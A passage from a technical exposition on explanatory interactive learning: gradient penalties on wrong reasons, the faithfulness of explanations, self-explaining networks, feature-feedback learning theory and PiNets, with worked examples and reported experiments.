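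The middle term is the penalty on wrong reasons. *A_nd* is 1 if the annotator has marked input *d* of example *n* as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in that input would change the sum of the classes' log probabilities. Squaring it penalizes large values disproportionately. Unmarked inputs add nothing to the penalty, so an example without a correction affects only the label loss.

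The last term, weight decay, keeps all the model's parameters θ small, whatever the annotator has marked. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two added terms count.

Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients in irrelevant places. They had also considered rewarding large gradients in relevant places, but nobody knows in advance how large those should be. Their method requires a new explanation of every annotated example throughout training, and LIME is too slow for that. On a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds to explain the classification of one handwritten digit, compared with 0.000045 seconds for the gradient.

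A logistic model with two inputs is enough to see the penalty at work. Its weights are 1 and 2, and it has no constant term. At the input (1, 1) the weighted sum is 3, and the probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.953. The annotator marks the second input as irrelevant. The derivative of the summed log-probabilities with respect to that input is

w₂(1 − p) − w₂p = w₂(1 − 2p) = 2 × (1 − 1.905) ≈ −1.81

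and squaring it gives a penalty of about 3.28, before multiplication by λ₁. If the example is positive, the label loss is only about 0.05, so the label gives the model hardly any reason to change. Weights of 3 and 0 would produce the same probability and the same label loss with no penalty at all, and training with the penalty moves the model in that direction. The model can also cut the penalty by becoming less confident. Lowering the first weight reduces it too, at about a sixth of the rate.

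The penalty fails when the model gives both classes equal probability. At p = 0.5, the factor 1 − 2p is zero, so the penalty is zero however large w₂ is. For example, at the input (1, −0.5), the weighted sum is 1 − 1 = 0, so p = 0.5 and the penalty is zero, although the model gives the irrelevant input twice the weight of the relevant one. With more than two classes, the same happens when the model gives all of them equal probability.

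This is awkward for active learning, because uncertainty sampling queries the examples with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5. Correcting the explanation of such an example will do almost nothing until the model has fitted the example's label and its probability has moved away from 0.5. Penalising only the predicted class's log-probability would instead make the penalty small where the model is confident, about 0.009 at (1, 1). Ross and colleagues tried both versions and found the sum over classes slightly more stable.

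Developers normally choose a constant such as λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-out data, but held-out data from the same source contain the same confounder. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the label loss and the penalty are about the same size. In the two-input example, this gives a λ₁ of about 0.015, while most of their experiments used 1,000.

They tested the loss on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with grey corner squares that reveal the label only in training, like the patches on Teso and Kersting's clothes. Their network scored 96% on ordinary digits but 55% on Decoy MNIST. Masking the squares in every training image restored its accuracy to the level it had reached on ordinary digits. On the colors problem, which Teso and Kersting later reused, about 1,000 masks switched the network from one rule to the other. Fifty were enough when every training batch included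 some of the annotated images.

For cases where nobody knows which reasons are wrong, Ross and colleagues proposed training a model, marking the features it relied on most as irrelevant, training another, and repeating. A person can then compare the models and pick the one with the most sensible reasons. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered the accuracy lost to the squares.

### The network after correction

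Schramowski and colleagues applied the penalty to gradients at the last convolutional layer, which GradCAM uses, rather than at the pixels. The physiologists' decision about the background determined every mask, with ones outside the leaf and zeros on it. The researchers then retrained the network from the same starting weights. They describe this interaction as simulated. The network chose no queries, and no expert reviewed the images individually.

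| Test images | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, unaltered | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Three colours, unaltered | 89% | 87% |

After the correction, the hyperspectral network's heatmaps lay on the leaf for both groups, and for inoculated discs they often highlighted spots the network had ignored before. It could still recognise inoculated discs that had no visible symptoms. The fall from 99% to 95% does not show that the correction made the network worse, because the unaltered test images still contain the clue from the agar. In one of the two tests without that clue, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing, while the corrected one scored 82%. This is good evidence that the penalty changed the network and not only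 its heatmaps, which matters because the researchers had set λ₁ by looking at the heatmaps.

The penalty didn't fully stop the network from using the background, though. Its score fell from 95% to 87% and 82% when the background changed. This may be partly because each cell in the last convolutional layer draws on a wide area of the image. A cell over the leaf can carry information from the agar beside it, and the penalty doesn't apply to that cell.

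The researchers tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000 on the three-colour network, and none gave acceptable heatmaps in every run. The hyperspectral network could use wavelengths outside the visible range instead of the agar. A penalty only discourages the use of wrong features, so the network needs other features to rely on. Tests on synthetic data in *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) suggest a similar limitation. Penalties removed a model's reliance on a confounder when the confounder was correlated only with features already known to be relevant, and did much less otherwise. Even in the favourable case, they worked in linear models but not in neural networks.

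Schramowski and colleagues also corrected a network that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. After the correction, its heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The researchers didn't report the network's accuracy on horses without the tag, so it is unclear whether it had become better at recognising them.

### Trust among 106 people

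The same study repeated Teso and Kersting's trust experiment on a larger scale. The researchers recruited 106 people through Facebook and a student forum in Darmstadt and gave them the same rule about white top corners. Each person watched a simulated model classify 30 images. The model got about half of the first ten right, about 70% of the next ten, and all of the last ten.

One group of 33 people saw no explanations. A second group of 36 saw dots on the two most relevant pixels, and the dots stayed on the top corners from the sixth image onwards. A third group of 37 also saw dots, which stayed on a wrong pair of pixels from the twelfth image onwards.

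After each set of ten images, participants rated how much they trusted the model to have learned the correct rule. By the end, trust had risen significantly among people who saw no explanations and people who saw correct ones. It didn't change significantly among people who saw wrong ones, even though the model finished with ten correct answers in a row. That group also scored lower than the other two on a general questionnaire about trust in automation. The other two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

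This agrees with what the 17 students reported. Wrong explanations reduce trust, while any gain from correct ones is too small for either study to detect. Nobody in the larger study corrected an explanation either, but its results reveal a danger in training on explanations. If training corrects the heatmaps but not the fault in the model, people lose a warning sign they would have acted on.

### Six methods compared

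Most later variants of the loss keep its structure but penalise a different kind of explanation. The comparison by Friedrich and colleagues that included counterexamples also covered five such methods, on digits as well as clothes. RRR is the original loss from Ross and colleagues, and RRR-G applies it to GradCAM. RBR ("right for better reasons") uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction. CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalization) splits the network's output into the part that comes from the marked area and the rest, and penalises the first part. In HINT (human importance-aware network tuning), the annotator marks the right area instead of the wrong one, and the loss rewards GradCAM heatmaps that match it.

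| Method | Test accuracy, digits | Test accuracy, clothes |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| RRR-G | 97.4% | 78.6% |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% |
| Trained without patches | 98.8% | 89.1% |

On both datasets, RRR performed as well as the network trained without patches. HINT didn't help on the clothing images, probably because rewarding attention to the clothing doesn't stop a network from also using the patch.

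A sound method's score should change little when the masks mark arbitrary areas. RRR's rose by only 3.3 points on the digits and 1.4 on the clothes. CDEP gained 17.8 points on the digits, almost as much as the 18.2 it gained with correct masks, so most of its benefit there can't have come from what the annotator marked. RBR lost 22.1 points on the digits and 37.3 on the clothes.

In practice, people often correct a model after it has learned a shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues therefore let a network train on the patches for 50 epochs (passes through the data) before switching the corrections on. Every method except CDEP and RBR recovered. RRR's accuracy dropped sharply before it rose, perhaps because λ₁ needed more tuning.

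Accuracy reveals that a model relies on a confounder only if the test data lack that confounder, so Friedrich and colleagues also measured the explanations. Their wrong-reason score is the share of the confounder's area that an explanation highlights. A pixel counts as highlighted if its value exceeds the average over all the explanations of the test images. A score of zero means the explanation highlights none of the confounder, but the model may still rely on some other bad reason.

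On photographs of skin lesions with coloured patches, RRR-G cut the wrong-reason score under GradCAM from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy on test photographs without patches stayed at 88.4%. RRR-G trains the network to lower its GradCAM score, so Friedrich and colleagues are too generous in counting the drop as a success in itself. The fall under LIME, from 63.6% to 34.7%, is better evidence because LIME wasn't used in training. With the patches penalised, heatmaps also revealed a confounder the researchers hadn't known about, the dark corners of some photographs. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, RRR also improved explanations without improving accuracy. It reduced the share of the background highlighted from 31% to around 20%, while accuracy fell from 74.6% to between 68% and 72%.

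### Repairing the model or only its explanation

A penalty on gradients can make them small without changing the model's behaviour much, because a gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. For example, if a network's output changes in steps with the shade of a patch, the gradient with respect to shade is zero on each step. The penalty at the training examples is then zero, but a large enough change in shade would still change the output.

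One way to look for this is to check a correction with a different explainer. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) corrected networks on Decoy MNIST and computed their wrong-reason scores under four explainers. One of the four, integrated gradients, averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

| Explainer used for the check | No correction | RRR | RRR-G | RBR | All three combined |
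|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| GradCAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 17.8% | 0.0% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 33.3% | 37.7% | 27.9% |

After training with RRR, which penalises input gradients, input gradients no longer highlight the squares, but LIME still highlights about a third of their area. Combining penalties lowers the scores under several explainers at once, but the score under LIME stays near 28% even with all three penalties.

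RRR's test accuracy of 98.8% equals that of a network that never saw the squares, so any reliance on the squares probably does little harm. Friedrich and colleagues' conclusion that the network still relies on wrong reasons therefore seems doubtful on this dataset, and LIME's explanations may be wrong instead. *Feature salience* (2026) offers a possible reason. The study trained networks on images with watermarks, only some of which were informative about the class, and concluded that explanations depend more on a feature's visual prominence than on its usefulness for the task. If so, a wrong-reason score can stay high for a conspicuous patch that the model has learned to ignore.

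The matter therefore has to be settled by testing how models behave, and Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, ran the most direct test. They placed clothes from Fashion-MNIST on photographic backgrounds and added a confounder, which was either a coloured square in the corner, a type of background matched to the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. The confounder matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images and was random in the test images. They trained some networks with objectives that penalised saliency outside the clothing or rewarded saliency maps that matched its outline. They trained others on additional copies of the images that showed only the clothing on a plain background, which closely resemble CAIPI's counterexamples.

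Acting on the saliency map raised the share of saliency on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The clothing-only copies raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller changes in the maps. Dembinsky and colleagues also tested each network on images containing only the clothing or only the confounder, to see what it was using. The clothing-only copies gave the clearest shift towards the clothing when the confounder was a square or a strongly matched background. Tints were harder to remove because they also cover the clothing.

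Penalties look much less effective in these results than in the ones on Decoy MNIST. The form of the penalty may explain part of the difference. Dembinsky and colleagues penalised the confounder's share of the total saliency, which a network can reduce by becoming more sensitive to the clothing while remaining just as sensitive to the confounder. Ross and colleagues penalised the size of the gradient itself, which a network can't reduce in this way.

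In one of the settings with a strongly matched square, combining all the objectives seemed to work. Accuracy rose, the network did better on clothing alone and worse on the square alone, and the saliency moved to the clothing. But when the researchers altered pixels in order of importance and watched for the prediction to change, they found that the explanations had become less faithful. The researchers think training had moved the explanations further towards the clothing than it had moved the model. An annotator who relied on the saliency maps would have overestimated how much training had corrected the model.

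In medical images too, heatmaps can focus more on the right region without consistently becoming more faithful to the model's behaviour. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to classify brain tumours in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They added a loss that penalised changes in the GradCAM heatmap when the image was cropped or flipped, and used no corrections from annotators. The share of the heatmap that fell on the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. Of three faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

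Several newer methods try to constrain the model's behaviour over a wider range of inputs. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, argue that penalties on local explanations work well only with strong smoothing of the whole model, which reduces accuracy. They instead train the model to keep its answer when the irrelevant parts of an input change. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) needs no hand-drawn masks. It trains another model to predict the confounder and penalises overlap between the two models' GradCAM heatmaps.

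Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep Ross and colleagues' penalty but apply it to a region around each training example. The region contains the points within a distance ε of the example that differ from it only in the masked inputs, and they penalise the largest gradient on those inputs found there. If the gradient stays below δ throughout the region, changing the masked inputs can alter the output by at most δε(1 + ε/2). In the staircase example, a large enough region would include the edge of a step, and the steep gradient there would be penalised. Searching the region exactly takes too much computation for a large network, so the method has to approximate the search, for instance by trying random points. Accuracy was about six points higher on average than with the best earlier methods, and masks for 20% of the training examples were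 enough. The quality of those masks mattered more than their number.

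## Networks that produce their own explanations

Teso and colleagues point out that when an unfaithful explanation leads an annotator to correct a fault the model doesn't have, the correction wastes the annotator's effort and teaches the model nothing. Self-explaining networks may avoid this problem because their explanations come from the computation that produces the prediction, not from a separate method.

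### Why LIME's explanations vary

LIME explains a prediction by hiding random selections of patches, so two runs on the same photograph can give different explanations. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "wolf" if the snow or the pale sky is visible, and 0.1 if neither is. Only four copies of the photograph are possible. The table shows the coefficients that LIME would find from different draws if it gave every copy equal weight and included a constant term.

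| Copies drawn | Snow | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Both visible, only snow visible, neither visible | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Both visible, only sky visible, neither visible | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| All four | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An annotator who saw the first explanation would cross out the snow, one who saw the second would cross out the sky, and neither would find out that the classifier can use both. Real runs use many more copies, but a picture with 30 patches has about a billion possible copies. Drawing more makes the explanations more consistent but slower to produce, because the classifier has to process each copy.

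In CAIPI, Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times per query, which removes components that appear by chance but takes ten times the computation. Repeating LIME can't remove an error that recurs in every run, such as the one caused by filling hidden patches with their average colour.

Explanations can also change when the input barely does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, added faint random noise to a picture of a handwritten digit. The network's probability for its answer moved by at most 0.0001, yet the post-hoc explanations changed considerably. To measure the problem, they searched the neighbourhood of an input *x* for the point *x′* that maximises

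‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where *e(x)* is the explanation of the prediction for *x*. A large value means that a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the explanation. LIME and SHAP, another method that probes a model with altered copies, did especially badly. An annotator who corrected an explanation from either method might have seen a different fault in a nearly identical picture.

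Some post-hoc methods do guarantee faithfulness. They look for the smallest set of inputs that, once fixed, keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other inputs take. In 2022, Teso and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet used these methods in explanatory interaction.

### A weighted sum with changing weights

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took linear regression as their starting point. A linear model is easy to read because each weight shows how much its feature raises or lowers the result, and the contributions simply add up. They kept the sum but let a neural network compute a new set of weights for every input:

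f(x) = Σ θ_j(x) · h_j(x)

Here *h_j(x)* is the amount of feature *j* in the input, and *θ_j(x)* is the weight of that feature for that input. The explanation is the list of amounts and weights. The features can be raw inputs, measurements that an expert designs, or concepts that the network learns.

Suppose such a network scores photographs for "wolf" using three measurements. The invented figures below are for a wolf in snow, before and after a correction.

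| Feature | Amount | Weight before | Contribution before | Weight after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face shape | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 1.98 |
| Snow | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Fur colour | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.10 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Total | | | 1.95 | | 1.93 |

Before the correction, the total of 1.95 gives "wolf" a probability of 0.88, and the annotator can see that most of that total comes from the snow. If the annotator marks snow as irrelevant, the learner can add the square of the snow weight, here 4, to the training objective. Retraining might then produce the weights on the right, which give almost the same probability, 0.87, while relying less on snow.

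This penalty has an advantage over Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty, which vanishes when a model gives both classes equal probability. The squared snow weight stays at 4 however uncertain the network is, so a correction still has an effect on the examples that uncertainty sampling tends to query.

### Snow that acts through another weight

The network computes each weight from the whole input, so the weight on the face can depend on the snow. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that, without further constraints, their network would be nearly as powerful as any other deep network and no easier to interpret. Suppose that after the correction the weight on the face follows this rule:

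θ_face = 0.2 + 2.5 × snow

With the snow at 0.8, the weight on the face is 2.2, as in the table, and the explanation assigns no credit to snow. But removing the snow lowers that weight to 0.2, the total from 1.93 to 0.13, and the probability of "wolf" from 0.87 to 0.53. The network still relies on snow, and the annotator can no longer see this in its explanation.

To discourage such hidden effects, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a stability term to the training objective. When the features are the raw inputs, the term is

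‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

which compares how sensitive the score really is to each input with the weight in the explanation. In the example, the true sensitivity to snow is

∂f/∂snow = θ_snow + face × ∂θ_face/∂snow = 0 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25

The explanation gives snow a weight of 0, so the stability term is 2.25, and training reduces it. When the features are not raw inputs, the term also depends on how each feature changes with the input. A constant λ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

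Like other penalties on gradients, the stability term would miss a weight on the face that changed in steps as the snow increased.

Making the explanations stable reduces accuracy only slightly, at least on simple data. On handwritten digits, the network scored 99.11% without the stability term and 98.7% with the strongest setting tested. Its explanations were much more stable than those of the post-hoc methods on several datasets.

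The evidence that the explanations are faithful is weaker. The researchers set each feature's weight to zero in turn and checked whether the predicted probability fell most for the features with the highest weights. But setting a weight to zero always lowers the sum by that feature's contribution. A network could therefore do well on this test even if snow affected its prediction by changing the weight on the face. Changing the snow in the photograph and recomputing all the weights would be a better test.

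A developer has to build a network this way from the start, so the approach can't explain a model that already exists. Large language models don't have this structure, and researchers have struggled to fully explain how they work.

### CALIMOCHO

*CALIMOCHO* (Teso, 3rd International Tutorial & Workshop on Interactive Adaptive Learning, 2019) put self-explaining networks into the explanatory active learning loop. The method can select queries by margin, picking the example with the smallest gap between the probabilities of its two most probable labels. With two classes, this is the same as uncertainty sampling. The annotator sees the prediction and the weights behind it, and can correct both.

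People's corrections are usually incomplete. An annotator might cross out the snow without checking the fur colour, and few people could say whether the weight on the face should be 2.2 or 2.5. A loss that required the network to match a full set of correct weights would need information that the annotator doesn't have. Teso therefore designed a ranking loss for corrections that may be partial and less than ideal. Ranking losses in general require only that some things score higher than others. A simple one for the wolf would be

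max(0, 1 − |θ_face| + |θ_snow|)

The loss equals 2.5 with the weights from before the correction (0.5 for the face and 2.0 for the snow) and zero with the weights from after it. It does not depend on the fur colour. The loss is also zero when the face has a weight of 4 and the snow still has a weight of 2, so an annotator who wants the network to ignore snow completely needs a penalty on the snow weight itself.

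Teso's experiments used the colors problem from CAIPI and included runs with LIME. Teso and colleagues later cited the work to support the point that LIME's random sampling can give an imprecise picture of how a model decides. The colors problem suits this comparison because the relevant pixels are known. However, it is an artificial problem with only 25 pixels, and Teso describes the experiments as preliminary. The method also assumes that the features are given and fixed, which is reasonable for a small grid of coloured pixels but not for photographs, which have no ready-made features for concepts such as snow.

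### EXPLEARN

Even with a network whose weights are easy to correct, nothing guarantees that repeated corrections will lead to a good model. Behrens, Teso and Mottin (2021), in *Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations*, offered such a guarantee with an algorithm called EXPLEARN. It treats the exchange as a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a reward only for the one it picked. Each round has four steps:

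1. An example arrives. The learner does not choose it, so this is explanatory interactive learning but not active learning.
2. The learner picks a prediction and an explanation together.
3. The user gives the pair a score.
4. The learner updates its estimate of how scores depend on the example, the explanation and the prediction.

The regret in a round is the best available score minus the score of the pair the learner picked. If the best pair would have scored 0.9 and the learner's pair scored 0.6, the regret is 0.3.

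EXPLEARN estimates scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of a new pair from the scores of similar ones. For each pair it gives an expected score μ and a standard deviation σ, and the learner picks the pair with the highest value of

μ + √β · σ

Suppose that "wolf, because of the face" has an expected score of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and "wolf, because of the ears" has an expected score of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Adding β = 1 standard deviation to each expected score gives 0.75 and 0.80, so the learner shows the annotator the explanation about the ears. The annotator therefore doesn't always see the explanation with the highest expected score, because one with a more uncertain score could turn out to be better.

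EXPLEARN inherits its guarantee from an existing theorem about bandits. With high probability, the total regret after *T* rounds grows no faster than

√(T · γ_T · β_T)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here γ_T depends on the kernel, the function that defines which examples, explanations and predictions count as similar. Because β_T itself grows with γ_T, this bound brings the average regret per round down to zero only if γ_T grows more slowly than the square root of *T*.

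The theorem assumes that the user's scores come from a fixed function of limited complexity, plus noise that averages to zero. Behrens and colleagues argue that developers can meet the complexity condition by choosing a universal kernel, which can approximate any reward function as closely as desired. But a function that the kernel can only approximate may still be too complex for the theorem to apply.

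A more serious problem is that the guarantee does not cover faithfulness. Behrens and colleagues call the explanations exact because the model outputs them along with its predictions. But EXPLEARN doesn't compute the prediction from the explanation. It picks the pair of prediction and explanation with the highest expected score, and the score depends on whether the user considers the explanation correct. The learner could therefore learn to give explanations about faces because they score well, while still using snow to choose the label. Jacovi and Goldberg would call such explanations plausible rather than faithful. Behrens and colleagues do want the reward to stay the same when a feature marked irrelevant by the explanation changes, but they leave stronger ways of ensuring this consistency to future work.

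EXPLEARN was tested on the colors problem and on 1,372 genuine and counterfeit banknotes, where the explanations were paths through a decision tree. A program computed the scores. Average regret fell over 100 rounds on both datasets, though on the banknotes it levelled off after about 60. EXPLEARN's way of picking pairs generally did better than random picking, but less clearly on the banknotes.

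The choice of kernel also mattered. Adding the kernels for examples and explanations, instead of multiplying them, implies that the best explanation for one example is the best for every other example with the same label. Adding generally worked better on the colors problem, where the relevant pixels are in the same place in every image. The same assumption would be a poor one for photographs, where the wolf can be anywhere.

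EXPLEARN would be hard to use on photographs. Even an image of 25 pixels has about 33.5 million possible sets of relevant pixels, and finding the best one can take an impractical amount of computation. Scores are also less informative than corrections, since a score of 0.4 doesn't show which pixel is wrong.

### Discriminative feature feedback

Dasgupta and colleagues introduced another approach with a guarantee, discriminative feature feedback, in 2018. The learner justifies each prediction by pointing to an earlier example, and the teacher responds to mistakes by naming a feature that tells the two apart. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, illustrate it with a learner that mistakes a horse for a zebra:

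1. A picture of a horse arrives.
2. The learner predicts "zebra" and shows an earlier picture of a zebra as its reason.
3. If the prediction were right, the teacher would give no feedback.
4. Because it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label, "horse", and a feature that is true of the new picture but not of the earlier one, in this case having no stripes.

The original guarantee applies when the examples fall into *m* groups. Every example in a group has the same label, and for any two groups with different labels, some feature is true of every example in one and of none in the other. Under these conditions, the 2018 algorithm makes at most on the order of m² mistakes, according to *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022).

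A simple learner shows where the square comes from. For each group it has met, it stores one example and a list of features that rule out using that example to justify a prediction. When it wrongly uses a stored zebra to justify a prediction about a horse, it adds "no stripes" to the zebra's list. Every horse in the group has no stripes, so the learner never repeats this mistake with that pair of groups. With m groups, there are m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and the learner may also make one mistake when it first meets each of the m − 1 groups it has no example of at the start. For four groups, that is at most 12 + 3 = 15 mistakes, however many features there are.

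This learner's explanations are faithful because it chooses the label by finding a stored example that its list does not rule out. The protocol alone does not guarantee faithfulness, since it requires only an earlier example with the predicted label. A deep network could predict "zebra" for any reason and then pick an earlier zebra as its explanation.

Bar Oz and colleagues extended the theory from groups to any class of possible teachers, where a teacher is a rule for giving both labels and features. They define the DFF dimension using a game in which an opponent picks the examples and the feedback, and tries to make all the learner's predictions wrong while staying consistent with at least one teacher in the class. The dimension is the largest number of rounds for which the opponent can do this, whatever the learner does.

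They proved that this dimension is the lowest limit on mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee. A learner achieves it by always choosing the prediction and example that would reduce the dimension most in the worst case, so each mistake reduces the dimension by at least one. In a version of the group model where up to *M* features define each of *R* groups, the dimension is at most R × M. With four groups of three features each, the learner would therefore make at most 12 mistakes.

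Bar Oz and colleagues constructed a problem in which a learner with feature feedback makes at most one mistake, while no learner that sees only labels can guarantee any limit on its mistakes. The problem is artificial, so it doesn't show how much feature feedback usually helps. The learner also has to be able to check whether a feature such as stripes is present, which is hard in photographs.

The protocol can miss a model that is right for the wrong reasons, because the teacher gives feedback only when the label is wrong. If the learner calls a wolf in snow "wolf" because an earlier wolf also stood in snow, the teacher doesn't correct it. The teacher can correct the reason only when the learner mislabels a later example, such as a husky in snow. The guarantee limits the number of wrong labels but not the number of bad reasons.

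Another difficulty is that human teachers make mistakes. Dasgupta and Sabato proved in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) that a learner can cope with some wrong feedback in the group model, again with a limit on mistakes that doesn't depend on the number of features. If a learner that sees only labels can master a problem with a limited number of mistakes when every label is correct, it can also approach the best achievable error rate when some labels are wrong. Bar Oz and colleagues found that with feature feedback, this is true for only some classes of teachers. Richer feedback can therefore make a learner more vulnerable to a teacher's errors.

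### Graph networks with misleading explanations

Graph networks provide some of the most direct evidence on whether building explanations into a network makes them faithful. In a common design, one part of the network picks a small set of nodes and links as the explanation, and another part predicts the label using only that set. The explanation therefore looks as if it must be faithful.

The explanations that self-explainable graph neural networks (GNNs) produce are often unfaithful to how the networks make their predictions. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, found that these networks do not guarantee faithfulness, which varied widely between datasets. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, showed that many such networks can reach the lowest possible error while giving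 explanations unrelated to how they infer the label.

This can happen because the part that picks the nodes receives the whole graph. Suppose a network assesses loan applications, and every application contains two harmless nodes, A and B. The first part could highlight A for men and B for women, and the second part could then approve the application when A is highlighted and refuse it when B is. Anyone who looked at the explanation would see only a harmless node. Crossing out that node might not help, because the network could learn to use another node to signal the applicant's sex.

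Azzolin and colleagues found that an attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of sensitive information, and that they can also emerge unintentionally. The unintentional case is more worrying for explanatory active learning, since annotators would have no reason to suspect it. The researchers' new measure of faithfulness reliably detected both planted and unintended explanations.

An explanation can also mislead by being too short. Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing everything outside the explanation to see whether the prediction stays the same, and by changing the explanation itself to see whether the prediction changes. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) points out that some networks highlight only a minimal set of nodes that is enough to identify the class, whereas a faithful explanation would include every cause of the prediction. If a molecule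 contains two copies of a toxic group, for example, the minimal explanation shows only one, and removing it doesn't change the prediction. The paper proves that such explanations can have zero faithfulness on some tasks. An annotator who corrected the one bad reason shown would leave any others in place.

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* shows that an explanation may score well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another, so a single good score is weak evidence. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, trace part of the problem to training objectives that don't directly reward faithfulness. They propose training the network to give self-consistent explanations.

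### PiNets

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, criticise self-explaining networks that learn their own features. Such a network multiplies weights from one black box by features from another, and if the annotator doesn't know what a feature means, its weight explains little. Their alternative, PiNets (pointwise-interpretable networks), keeps the weighted sum but uses features that the developer specifies, such as the pixels themselves:

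y = a + b² · Σ π_d(x) · x_d

Here *x_d* is the value of pixel *d*, and *π_d(x)* is its weight, between 0 and 1. The network also learns the constants *a* and *b*. The map of weights is the explanation, and the prediction follows from it by simple arithmetic.

The researchers trained PiNets to detect triangles in artificial images of squares, circles and triangles. To score each map, they multiplied the share of the triangles' area it captured by the share of the remaining area it left out. A map that captured 90% of the triangles' area and left out 80% of the rest would score 0.72.

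When a simple layer computed the weights, the network classified the images accurately, but its maps scored close to chance. Earlier layers had in effect already classified the image, and the last layer spread the result over the pixels in a pattern unrelated to the triangles. This confirms a warning from Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, that adding a separate structure for contributions does not guarantee that the contributions will be meaningful. An annotator could not correct such a map, even though its values do add up to the prediction.

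The maps improved greatly when the researchers replaced the simple layer with one that preserves the layout of the image, and they then scored higher than GradCAM's heatmaps. But when the researchers used the best cut-off for turning each kind of map into a plain outline, only PiNets trained with extra techniques matched or beat GradCAM. PiNets took about twice as long to train as ordinary networks, but afterwards they produced explanations almost instantly, which is useful when an annotator is waiting.

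Corrections could also take little work. Giving the network the true outlines of the triangles in 25 training images, about 3% of the total, made its maps nearly perfect without reducing accuracy, and an annotator could draw 25 outlines in an afternoon. However, the program that generated the images supplied these outlines, so they contained no errors. The images also had no planted confounder, so the experiment doesn't show that corrections can stop a PiNet from relying on a bad reason.

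In a second experiment, the researchers trained a PiNet to estimate how much of a satellite image was under water. Its training data included no outlines of the flooded area, yet its maps came fairly close to those of a network trained on hand-drawn outlines. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap with the true area of water, the PiNet's maps scored 0.256 and the other network's scored 0.332. When outlines are too expensive, asking annotators for a quantity instead of a label may therefore be another way to get better explanations.

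In a PiNet, snow can still affect the weight on a wolf's face, because each pixel's weight depends on the whole image. Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge this problem with the example of a network that highlights a cat but uses the litter box beside it to find the cat. They test for such reliance by keeping only the highlighted pixels and running the network again. If the prediction changes, the map has left out something the network was using. When they added a penalty for differences between the maps from the two runs, the networks' accuracy fell much less in this test. An annotator who saw both maps could notice that a classifier recognises a wolf's face only when there is snow around it.

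## Correcting concepts and image parts instead of pixels

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "expensive" and its heatmap covers a red sports car. Even a more faithful heatmap wouldn't show the annotator whether the colour, the type of car or the presence of a car mattered, because all three occupy the same pixels. The annotator also can't mark only the colour as irrelevant, because crossing out the red pixels crosses out the car as well.

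Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, demonstrated the problem with coloured handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in the training images but not in the test images, and a network scored 100% on the training images but 23% on the test images. It mistook one test zero, which had the colour of the training nines, for a nine. GradCAM highlighted the zero, so the explanation would have looked correct to an annotator. CDEP, one of the penalties that Friedrich and colleagues later compared, reached only 31% on a version of this task.

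Stammer and colleagues therefore moved both the explanation and the correction from pixels to concepts, which are features a person can name, such as "grey" or "large cube".

### From an image to a table of objects

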